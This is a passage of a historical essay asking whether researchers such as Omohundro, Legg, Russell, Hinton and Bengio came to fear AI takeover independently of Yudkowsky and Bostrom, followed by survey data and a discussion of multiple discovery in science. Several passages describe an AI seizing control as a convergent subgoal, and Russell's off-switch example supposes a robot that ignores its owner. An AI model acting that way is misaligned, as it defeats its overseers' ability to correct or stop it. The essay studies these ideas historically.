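Omohundro was close to the advocates when he made this argument. *The Singularity Summit 2007* (Omohundro 2007) says that he sat on the advisory board of Yudkowsky's institute. It also says that he spoke about self-improving AI, the subject of a separate but related paper, at the institute's conference that September, which about 1,000 people attended. In Memphis he credited Carl Shulman, a member of the advocates' circle, with several additions. There is no sign that he was worried before he knew the advocates, so he belongs in the grade of people who had met them. But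 he reached the worry by his own route, through buggy software and microeconomics, and he might well have done so without them.

His worry was also different. In an interview, *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* (Goertzel 2011), he objected to the phrase "existential risk" because it assumes we know what existence we are risking. He was more concerned that people who could redesign themselves might lose love, humour and music without noticing. He thought a single AI system in charge would be fragile, because a mistake in its design could quickly become irreversible, and he preferred many systems that kept one another in check.

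In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls expecting his audiences to agree that there was a problem and start designing safe systems. Instead, some people stood up and screamed, red in the face, though his nine-year-old nephew followed the reasoning easily. The audiences' anger suggests that the argument was not common knowledge among technical people by 2008.

### Legg's thesis

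Shane Legg, a New Zealander who did his doctorate in Switzerland, proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). He defined it as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. A system's score is the sum of its performance in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The score doesn't depend on whether the system's goals are good, so the definition fits easily with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Legg ended by warning that if people wait until intelligent machines seem imminent, it will be too late to think the problem through.

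Legg had ties to the movement. He had posted on SL4, and the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, and the next year he told LessWrong in an interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. He had read Kurzweil by about 2000 and might have started to worry without Yudkowsky, but nobody can now separate Kurzweil's influence on him from Yudkowsky's.

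### The panel at Asilomar

None of these people spoke for mainstream AI research. The nearest thing to an official view came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the field's long-term future in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants. They included Oren Etzioni, who in 1994 had tried to give software a version of Asimov's first law, and Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

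They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, say the panel chose the site partly for its symbolism but mainly because it was an excellent place for a reflective meeting. One of the three subgroups considered intelligence explosions and loss of control, and the panel was sceptical about both. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. It took other dangers more seriously, including malware that learns about its victims.

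The panel considered the worry before dismissing it, but its interim report gives no counterargument to Good or Omohundro. The report describes steady progress in AI, at a pace that AI scientists themselves found somewhat disappointing, so the panel seems to have judged the danger mainly by how far off it looked. Michie's group had done much the same in 1972. But the 2009 panel also wanted research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. These were reasonable first steps towards a field, although the panel did not go on to found one.

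Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who chaired the panel with Horvitz, says in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman) that the warnings at the time came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. That supports the view that progress would have worried insiders eventually, but the evidence is confounded because Bostrom's book was by then already out or about to appear.

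The panel would probably have existed without the advocates. Its report mentions public excitement about Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a film based on it, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom, although the institute's conferences had added to the excitement. LessWrong's members seem to have missed the report when it came out. The panel had one lasting result that was largely independent of the advocates. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces a long-running study of AI's effects on society back to the panel, though that study covers far more than existential risk.

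### The count

| Writer | Likely sources of the worry | Grade | Technical research on the problem by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler, Kaczynski | Common background | No |
| Hibbard, 2001 | Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec, Asimov | Common background, but with his own proposal | Yes |
| De Garis, 1989–2005 | Good, his own work on artificial brains | Common background | No |
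| Rees, 2003 | Vinge, Kurzweil, Leslie | Common background | No |
| Posner, 2004 | Fiction, popular books on technology and extinction | Common background | No |
| Omohundro, 2007–2008 | Good, Kurzweil, the Singularity Institute | Had met the advocates, but with his own argument | Yes |
| Legg, 2008 | Kurzweil, SL4 | Had met the advocates | Yes |

Nobody in the table reached the worry by their own reasoning alone, and the five who reached it from common background overlap. Joy started from Kurzweil, Hibbard had read both Joy and Kurzweil, and Rees and Posner surveyed ideas that Kurzweil and others had already made popular. If people who drew on the same source count together, as they did for the period before 1970, the five count as about two. One is a group around Kurzweil and Moravec, and the other is de Garis, who had started from Good's machine a decade earlier. Both would have existed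 without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so the worry would almost certainly have been in print in the 2000s without them.

Without the advocates, the only researcher left in the table is Hibbard, in Madison, who published his proposal in a computer graphics newsletter. He found most of his early critics on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started, and his later work might have looked different, or stopped, without them. There were probably others, though. We remember Hibbard partly because he argued with Yudkowsky, and anyone who did similar work in those years without finding SL4 would be very hard to trace today.

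## Did Russell, Hinton and Bengio reach the worry by their own routes?

Hibbard's proposal for loving machines had few readers beyond a mailing list. From about 2014, much more prominent people began to share the worry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. If scientists like these had become worried on their own, a field would probably have formed around them without the early advocates, because they could attract students and money far more easily than Michie could.

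All three had encountered the advocates' arguments years before they raised the alarm. Hinton seems to have needed those arguments least and Bengio most.

### Russell's old question

The last chapter of the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 1995, includes a short section called "What if we do succeed?" It borrows a joke from a David Lodge novel in which someone confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. Russell and Norvig thought AI researchers were just as unprepared for the equivalent question. Yudkowsky was then a teenager who had not yet decided to build a superintelligence, so he didn't influence the section. But Russell and Norvig didn't develop an answer, and Russell went on doing ordinary AI research for almost twenty years.

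Russell had the common background too. When de Quetteville asked him, in *Will AI rule the world?*, whether it shocked him that his own field might endanger his species, he said he had read a lot of science fiction as a child. In the early 1980s, the idea of human-level machines was so far from respectable that his Oxford professors laughed when he said he was going to Stanford to study AI.

By its third edition, in 2010, the textbook discussed Yudkowsky's friendly AI and Omohundro's drives. Norvig may have added them, since he had spoken at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference, but Russell can hardly have missed them in his own book. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote that mostly outsiders were then asking whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, and that by 2013 he had decided the question belonged in the mainstream. So by his own account, outsiders took it up before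 he did.

His solution came to him separately. Around that time, while listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro, he realized that the purpose of AI should be to improve the quality of human experience, but that an AI doesn't know what that is. He came to think that his whole discipline had started from a mistaken definition, which called a machine intelligent if its actions could be expected to achieve *its* objectives. People must then state those objectives correctly. He proposed building machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives, and which know that they are unsure what those are.

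The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept an off switch. Suppose a robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its owner would like the kitchen repainted, which would be worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that she would hate it, which would cost 20. If it goes ahead without letting her stop it, it can expect 8 − 4 = 4 points. If it lets her stop it, it gets 10 points when she approves and loses nothing when she doesn't, for an average of 8. So the robot does better by letting her switch it off, even though it thinks she will probably like the new kitchen.

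This avoids the problem that Soares and Yudkowsky ran into when they tried to assign a fixed number of points to being switched off. But the robot gains from deferring only if it is uncertain, so a robot that becomes certain and is wrong is as dangerous as before. A robot that thinks its owner often misjudges her own interests may also prefer to ignore her.

Russell's diagnosis is close to Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with badly stated purposes, which Russell quotes in *Human Compatible*. He could have reached the worry by that route without Yudkowsky or Bostrom. He also raised the subject publicly before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, first at a panel at a major AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he wrote in a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI's long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it at all.

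After that Russell worked closely with the advocates. The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), calls Russell one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI. Russell told the magazine that Bostrom and others had listed problems that superintelligence might cause, and that as far as he knew nobody had shown that they weren't real. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, describes a public lecture he gave in Cambridge for CSER, the centre that Rees and Tallinn had co-founded. In his abstract, which CSER published, he called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". In 2016 he set up his own research centre at Berkeley with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

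Russell could also answer AI researchers as one of their own, which the advocates could not. When many colleagues said the danger was too remote to think about, he told them a story about physicists. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In slides hosted by Yudkowsky's institute, Russell also responds to Andrew Ng's remark that the worry is like fretting about overpopulation on Mars. He compares the situation to spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe.

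Szilard's case supports the claim that a breakthrough can come suddenly, but provides little evidence of how often that happens. It was enough to answer people who felt sure they had decades.

### Hinton and the immortal machines

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote speech at a Royal Society meeting in London, which Bostrom also attended. He told Bostrom there that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When The New Yorker's reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton compared it to a child trying to control its parents, and said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things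 controlling more intelligent ones.

So by 2015 Hinton already had the core of the worry, and he probably didn't need Bostrom to get there. He did nothing about it for eight years because he thought the machines were half a century away.

In May 2023 Hinton resigned from Google so he could talk about the danger. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become cleverer than people, and thought they were already very close to it. His reasons, which Brown sets out in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, come mostly from comparing computers with brains.

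Hinton had long assumed that making computer models more like the brain would make them better. But GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain and seemed to hold about a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. He concluded that the computer's way of learning might be better than the brain's.

Computers can also share what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections, which are numbers. A company can run thousands of identical copies, train each on different data, and combine the changes, so that every copy gains what the others learned. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to explain things in words, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second, a figure Bengio uses when he retells Hinton's argument. At that speed, reading out the connection strengths of a network with a trillion connections, at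 16 bits each, would take about 13,000 years.

Hinton also said that "we've got immortality, but it's not for us," because a digital mind can outlast its hardware. Anyone who has kept its weights can run the same mind on another machine.

These reasons explain why machines might overtake people soon, but not why they would be dangerous. Hinton thought they would be dangerous because people would sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals, and the systems would quickly work out that gaining more control helps with almost any other goal. This is instrumental convergence, which Omohundro had argued for since 2008 and Bostrom since 2012. Hinton may have picked it up from them or from the many people who repeated it, or he may have thought of it himself, as McCarthy partly did in 1972.

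Hinton seems to have developed the comparison between brains and computers himself. Bostrom also listed the advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence*, but Hinton had been trying to design low-power computers that learn more like brains, and the difficulty helped convince him that digital computers were better. He could have reached that conclusion the same way without Bostrom.

### A student in Bengio's laboratory

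David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning in Montreal, knew the advocates' arguments and had a worry of his own. He pressed both on Bengio, as he recounted in 2026.

When he started college in 2007, Krueger thought AI was science fiction. A fellow student who admired Kurzweil persuaded him that creating it would be the most important event in history. He took every related course he could find and concluded that machine learning was glorified statistics and that nobody knew how to build real AI. In the summer of 2009 he heard a five-minute talk on neural networks and loved the idea, but the speaker finished by saying they didn't work.

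Krueger was also losing faith in progress. The economist John Maynard Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week, but instead people competed for status while others starved. Krueger imagined a world in which companies let cheap, stupid algorithms decide who got a job or a place at a good school. He thought the same competition could eventually drive people to replace themselves with AI piece by piece, even though nobody wanted that.

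Krueger's argument is closer to Butler's, or to Maxwell Cade's arms race, than to the paperclip maximiser. He knew that people "in some obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments, and he thought they were pretty good. He was never quite convinced that a superintelligence would necessarily want to take over, but he thought reckless or negligent people might build one that did.

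In late 2012 Krueger started watching Hinton's online course on neural networks, which he had picked more or less by chance. Hinton's group had just won the main image-recognition competition by a wide margin. In the course, Hinton showed a network that wrote text one character at a time. The text rambled, but it included plausible new words. Krueger had thought human-level AI was probably a century away, but now it looked a couple of decades away. He decided in an afternoon to join a laboratory working on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

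Krueger went to Montreal in 2013 expecting to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, that they looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or that they hadn't thought about it. Most hadn't thought about it, though a few were in favour of being replaced. Once, over drinks, a colleague asked the table what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and that it was hard to predict anything after that. The others looked at him as if he were crazy.

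Krueger has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The record for 1970 to 2000 contains no such direct testimony about fear, but his is one man's account and concerns a later period.

Then *Superintelligence* came out. Krueger remembers that almost all the AI researchers he knew were annoyed by it, and thinks they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Bengio, one of his supervisors, played down the danger on Radio-Canada, saying that people read too much science fiction. He sent the interview to his group's mailing list, with an article criticising the open letter that had followed the Puerto Rico conference.

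Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He called for a radical refocusing of research, and thought political change was even more important because competition would push countries and companies to use powerful AI whatever the long-term risk. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them by Krueger and 11 by Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. (Whales are not a strong counterexample, since nobody on the other side had claimed that size was enough.)

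In the emails, Krueger also quoted the open letter's research agenda on why a machine might avoid being switched off, which cited the work of Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleagues. He pointed readers to a set of interviews on LessWrong's wiki as well. His worry had started with Kurzweil and a dislike of competition, but he relied on the advocates when he defended it to a sceptical expert.

He believes *Superintelligence* started discussions that would otherwise not have happened for a long time. His experience supports this for his own laboratory, where he had been for about a year and had mostly kept his views to himself. But Russell's article with Hawking had appeared a few months before the book, so some discussion would probably have happened anyway.

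The mockery faded by about 2016, when researchers held the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine learning conference. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they now said "That's cool" and talked about their own work. He felt as if they were humouring a member of a cult.

As late as 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. One reason they gave for this neglect was that most people had first met the idea in science fiction, and that lurid media reports deterred academics. The fiction of Butler, Čapek and Williamson kept the idea alive for a century, but it also made the idea harder for scientists to take up.

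### Bengio changes his mind

Bengio soon softened his view. According to Krueger, by about 2016 he thought the concern was valid and that it was good for a few people to work on it, but he considered other problems more pressing.

Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication and understood its argument "intellectually", but it didn't change how he felt about his work. Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and he expected society to benefit a great deal before any danger arose. He saw little point in designing safeguards for human-level AI because he thought it would be very different from existing methods.

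When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. He had thought that neural networks lacked a capacity for slow, deliberate reasoning and that adding it would require new ideas. GPT-4, released the following March, was better at reasoning, apparently just because OpenAI had used more computing power and data. Bengio had also been working for two years on a method that might provide what was still missing. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

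TIME reports that it took Bengio all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Much of his fear was that bad actors could cheaply turn a harmless chatbot into a weapon against democracy or public safety. He started "reading more about AI safety" only after this, and concluded that nobody knew how to make a capable AI agent controllable.

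Bengio therefore met the advocates' case through Krueger's emails in about 2015, through Russell's book in about 2019, and through his own reading in 2023. He thanks Krueger in the essay's acknowledgements. The case for independence is weaker for him than for Russell or Hinton. In an open letter to AI researchers on 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down his colleagues' arguments for a long time, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened much earlier to those who warned.

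The letter urges researchers who put safety first to leave the companies building the most capable AI. Bengio thinks that safety teams there aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Five days later, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that both men had signed another open letter.

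### Twenty-two words on extinction

On 30 May 2023, a few weeks after Hinton resigned, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger says he initiated the statement. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Hinton and Bengio among them, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

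In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and they wanted to open up discussion. Such a taboo can hide a widespread worry, because each person keeps quiet, assuming the others would think them mad. A one-sentence statement is a good way around this because people can sign it without agreeing on the cause of the danger, its timing or the solution.

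The statement is weaker evidence that the worry would have emerged anyway. Its signatories came to the worry by many routes, but the person who started the statement had read the advocates, and the organisation that published it had funding from Open Philanthropy. Without the advocates, Hinton would still have resigned from Google and given interviews, but several hundred experts might not have made a joint statement within the month.

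### Arguments and surprises

Two things could have changed these people's minds, namely hearing the arguments or seeing AI do something they hadn't expected.

| Person | Had met the advocates' arguments by | The surprise | Spoke out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | About 2010 | Possibly deep learning, from 2012 | 2013 |
| Krueger | 2012 | Hinton's course, 2012 | 2013, among colleagues |
| Bengio | 2014–15 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 | March 2023 |
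| Hinton | 2015 at the latest | GPT-4 and similar models, 2022–23 | May 2023 |

The timing clearly suggests that surprise at AI progress changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds. Both had known the arguments for about eight years, and both became worried within six months of ChatGPT's release. Both attribute the change to a new estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. They are not fully independent cases, because they had worked together for decades and admired each other, but Bengio signed the pause letter before Hinton went public.

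Krueger and Russell had already been asking what would happen if AI succeeded. The first successes of deep learning were enough to worry Krueger. They may have influenced Russell too, since he told The New Yorker in 2015 that nearly all his contemporaries were seeing progress they hadn't expected. People who had taken the question seriously seem to have needed less dramatic progress to become worried. This is one way the advocates could have made concern spread sooner, even where their arguments didn't convince anyone at first.

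Surprise alone isn't enough, though. LeCun saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio and had heard the same arguments, but he still dismissed the danger after 2023. He didn't think language models were a path to human-level intelligence, so their success gave him less reason to expect it sooner. Oren Etzioni, whose 1994 paper was about stopping software from doing harm, told The New Yorker he had decided long ago that the problem was too remote to think about productively. He said much of his disagreement with Bostrom was about time scales.

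Hinton's remark about children and parents suggests that he would have feared losing control of AI even without the advocates. Bengio's first fears in 2023 were largely about misuse, and he became convinced that nobody could control advanced AI after reading research that the advocates had helped to create. Without them, he would probably still have been alarmed in 2023, but at first more about terrorists and propaganda than about losing control of AI.

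### What other AI researchers thought

Famous converts may not be typical of AI researchers. In October 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts ran the largest survey of the field, with answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5%. By then ChatGPT had been out for almost a year and the extinction statement had made headlines around the world, so we can't tell from these answers who would have worried without either.

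Grace's 2016 survey is more informative because it came before the chatbots. She wrote to 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. The median respondent already put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5%. Grace also gave respondents a short version of Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with slightly wrong goals could be dangerous, and asked whether it identified an important problem. Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the LessWrong community, discusses the results, and its author mentions that Grace was his girlfriend.

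| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| A moderately important problem | 31% |
| An important problem | 34% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% |

Seventy percent thought the problem was at least moderately important, but sixty-three percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. McCarthy and his colleagues had said much the same at Lake Como.

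The answers also depended on the wording. When Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the experts gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2062. When she asked about every occupation instead, which is almost the same thing, the date moved to 2139. 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be right, but when she described such an explosion without naming it, the median chance they gave was 10%. Many of these researchers had probably never thought about it before the survey.

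That limits what we can conclude from the 70%. These people were judging an argument they had been shown, two years after *Superintelligence*, and agreeing with an argument is much easier than coming up with it. But most of the experts who answered did find Russell's argument reasonable, so whoever made it first would have found a receptive audience.

An earlier survey allows a rough comparison between people close to the advocates and people further away. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller questioned several groups, including attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-term effect of human-level AI would be an existential catastrophe. The most-cited researchers gave 8%, though only 29 of them replied. Enthusiasts in Bostrom's circles were evidently more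 worried than leading researchers, whose estimate was still far from zero.

People who were already worried ran all of these surveys. Bostrom was one of the advocates, and Yudkowsky's institute hosted AI Impacts. Etzioni, who was not worried, ran a small poll in 2016. He wrote to 193 fellows of AAAI, the association whose panel had met at Asilomar, and asked when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni took this to mean that experts saw no threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that he hadn't asked about threats, and that someone can expect superintelligence in 30 years and still want to prepare for it now.

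The best evidence of worry outside the advocates' circles is still Michie's 1972 poll, which he held seven years before Yudkowsky was born.

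## How often does an idea have a second discoverer?

Several people came to fear a machine takeover without having read Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Whether that is a lot depends on how often ideas in general occur to more than one person. Sociologists and historians have argued about this for a century, mostly using examples from science and invention, where publication dates and disputes over credit leave a good record.

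### Lists of coincidences

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are inventions inevitable?", which listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both worked out evolution by natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Such lists suggest that once a society has the necessary knowledge, someone will take the next step even if a particular person doesn't.

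Darwin and Wallace had a lot in common. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes that both grew up in a country full of industrial competition, and that both remembered Thomas Malthus's work on population at a critical moment. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, describes a more surprising coincidence. Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland and Takakazu Seki in Japan both found the unusual sequence now known as the Bernoulli numbers. Their work was published after their deaths, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. Two scholars who looked for contact between these mathematical cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent.

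The American sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery made independently by two or more people a "multiple", and a discovery made only once a "singleton". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) pointed out that the theory of multiples had itself been discovered independently more than once. Francis Bacon had described its main elements about 350 years earlier, and Merton's partial list of people who had stated it since the early nineteenth century includes Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and the editorial writers of the London *Times*.

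Merton thought nobody had developed the theory further because scientists found the subject painful. They want credit for being first, but they also think they should be modest about it. Sigmund Freud's biographer Ernest Jones wrote that Freud was never interested in priority, but Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which he was.

### Merton's claim about singletons

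Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went further than Ogburn and Thomas. He proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle, including singletons, the ones that only one person made. On this view, most singletons stay that way because one person publishes, and everybody else working toward the same result reads about it and stops. Darwin, for example, had written out his theory of natural selection by 1844. If he had published it then, Wallace would probably have read it, and the theory would not be on Ogburn and Thomas's list.

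Scientists seem to believe that someone else could make their discoveries, since they hurry into print and hide early results from their rivals. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries without having had the chance to read about his. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that Merton used these rediscoveries as evidence that the findings hadn't depended on Cavendish's particular mind.

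The claim is hard to test, though, and Merton called it "apparently incorrigible". If only one person made a discovery, Merton could always say that others were working towards it and stopped when they heard about it. But the historical record would look the same if nobody else would ever have made the discovery.

Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which he thought were still poorly understood. People who cite him tend to use the word "inevitable" less carefully. When two people solve a problem, we usually don't learn how many others worked on it and failed. If it takes fifty people working on a problem to make a solution likely, a funding agency that pays for only one project to avoid waste may get no solution.

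He also kept a role for genius. He thought that other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people of varying talent to replace that one person. So losing such a scientist could delay discoveries for a long time, even if it prevented none of them.

A discovery can also have no effect because nobody notices it. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, and mathematicians then learned that most of it was in a book Camille Jordan had published in 1870. Whitty quotes a likely explanation, that the theorem wasn't of much use until mathematicians were close to classifying the basic building blocks of finite groups. Merton argued that second and third discoverers are valuable because they make it more likely that someone will notice the discovery.

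### Blindfolded men in an orchard

In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested a way to estimate how often a discovery has a second discoverer. He imagined a tree with 1,000 apples, each standing for a possible discovery, and 1,000 blindfolded men who each grab one at random. Some men get an apple to themselves, some grab the same apple as another man, and many apples are left untouched. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea from 1978 onwards and eventually collected 1,434 multiples, or discoveries made independently by more than one person, to test it.

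If people make discoveries at random like this, the number of discoverers per possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, independent events:

P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery. μ is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

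We can't measure μ directly because we can't count the possible discoveries that nobody made. But P(3) divided by P(2) equals μ/3, so we can estimate μ from the discoveries made by two or three people. Merton's 1961 collection contained 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Dividing 51 by 179 gives 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. For 1,000 possible discoveries, that gives these rounded numbers:

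| People who make the discovery | Number of discoveries | Number of discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 425 | 0 |
| 1 | 364 | 364 |
| 2 | 155 | 311 |
| 3 | 44 | 133 |
| 4 or more | 11 | 47 |

People make 575 of these discoveries at least once, and 211 of them, or 37%, are multiples. Of the 855 discoverers, 491, or 57%, have at least one rival. The second percentage is higher because a discovery with three discoverers counts once in a list of discoveries and three times in a list of people. Similarly, most children in a town can have a brother or sister even if most families have only one child.

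The 57% is the chance that at least one other person makes the same discovery, so it is the relevant figure for what would have happened without a particular discoverer. The 37% is the share of discoveries in a complete history of science that would have more than one discoverer.

The estimate has two serious problems. The first is that the Poisson formula doesn't fit Merton's own list very well. With μ at 0.85, a list with 179 doublets should include about 11 discoveries made by four people and about 2 made by five or more. Merton's list has 17 of each, and two of its discoveries were made by nine people.

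The larger problem is that lists of multiples leave out singletons. Suppose that besides the 1,000 possible discoveries in the table there are 100,000 obscure ones, each with an average of 0.01 discoverers. People would make about 995 of the obscure ones, and about 5 of those would be multiples. A historian collecting multiples would find 160 doublets instead of 155 and the same 44 triplets, and would get almost the same estimate of μ. But the share of discoveries that are multiples would drop from 37% to 14%, because of nearly a thousand singletons that never appear on the list.

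### Counting ordinary research

A better method is to start with all the research in some field and count how much of it had a second discoverer. The economist Matt Clancy collects several attempts to do this in *How common is independent discovery?*

The sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966, and 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. A career contains many projects, though, and only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current one. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through their current projects on average, which implies that researchers are beaten to the result on about 2.5% of projects.

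Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. The field is unusually good for studying simultaneous discovery because researchers confidentially deposit almost every finished model in a shared database before they publish. This let Hill and Stein see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same protein. They found that this happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

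Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, not to whoever had filed first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, officials held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. There were 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014, and inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over roughly the same period. So even if every interference was a true case of independent invention, only about 0.02% of patents had one. (The real figure may be higher, since some inventors probably gave up once they knew they had lost.)

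Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would have happened if the first discoverer had dropped the project. This depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that someone publishes the result, given that nobody has yet. If a project takes a year and 2 to 3% of projects have a rival, the hazard rate is 2 to 3%. If that rate continues after the first discoverer stops, the result has a 97 to 98% chance of staying unpublished in a given year, and a 54 to 67% chance (0.97^20 to 0.98^20) of staying unpublished for twenty years.

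If a project takes two years, the yearly rate is lower, so the chance of a twenty-year gap rises to 74–82%. If the true rate is nearer 0.1%, a gap that long is almost certain.

Part of the difference between the 2.5% annual chance and the 57% chance of a rival is that the Poisson model ignores timing. It counts a rival who appears thirty years later the same as one who appears the next month. The two figures could both be right about the same idea, since at 2.5% a year the chance of a second discoverer reaches 57% after about 34 years. For many purposes, though, a 34-year delay would matter as much as the idea never arriving.

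Clancy acknowledges that he is assuming a lot. The hazard rate might rise as people learn more about the surrounding subject, or fall as researchers move on to something else. The rate is hard to measure directly because anyone who could repeat a discovery usually hears about it first and doesn't bother. He estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over the following decade, but he puts little weight on the number.

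Wars provide a cruder test, since they limit scientists' access to the other side's work. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike throughout the war, so they were increasingly working on different things. If discoveries were inevitable, the two sides should have kept making the same ones separately.

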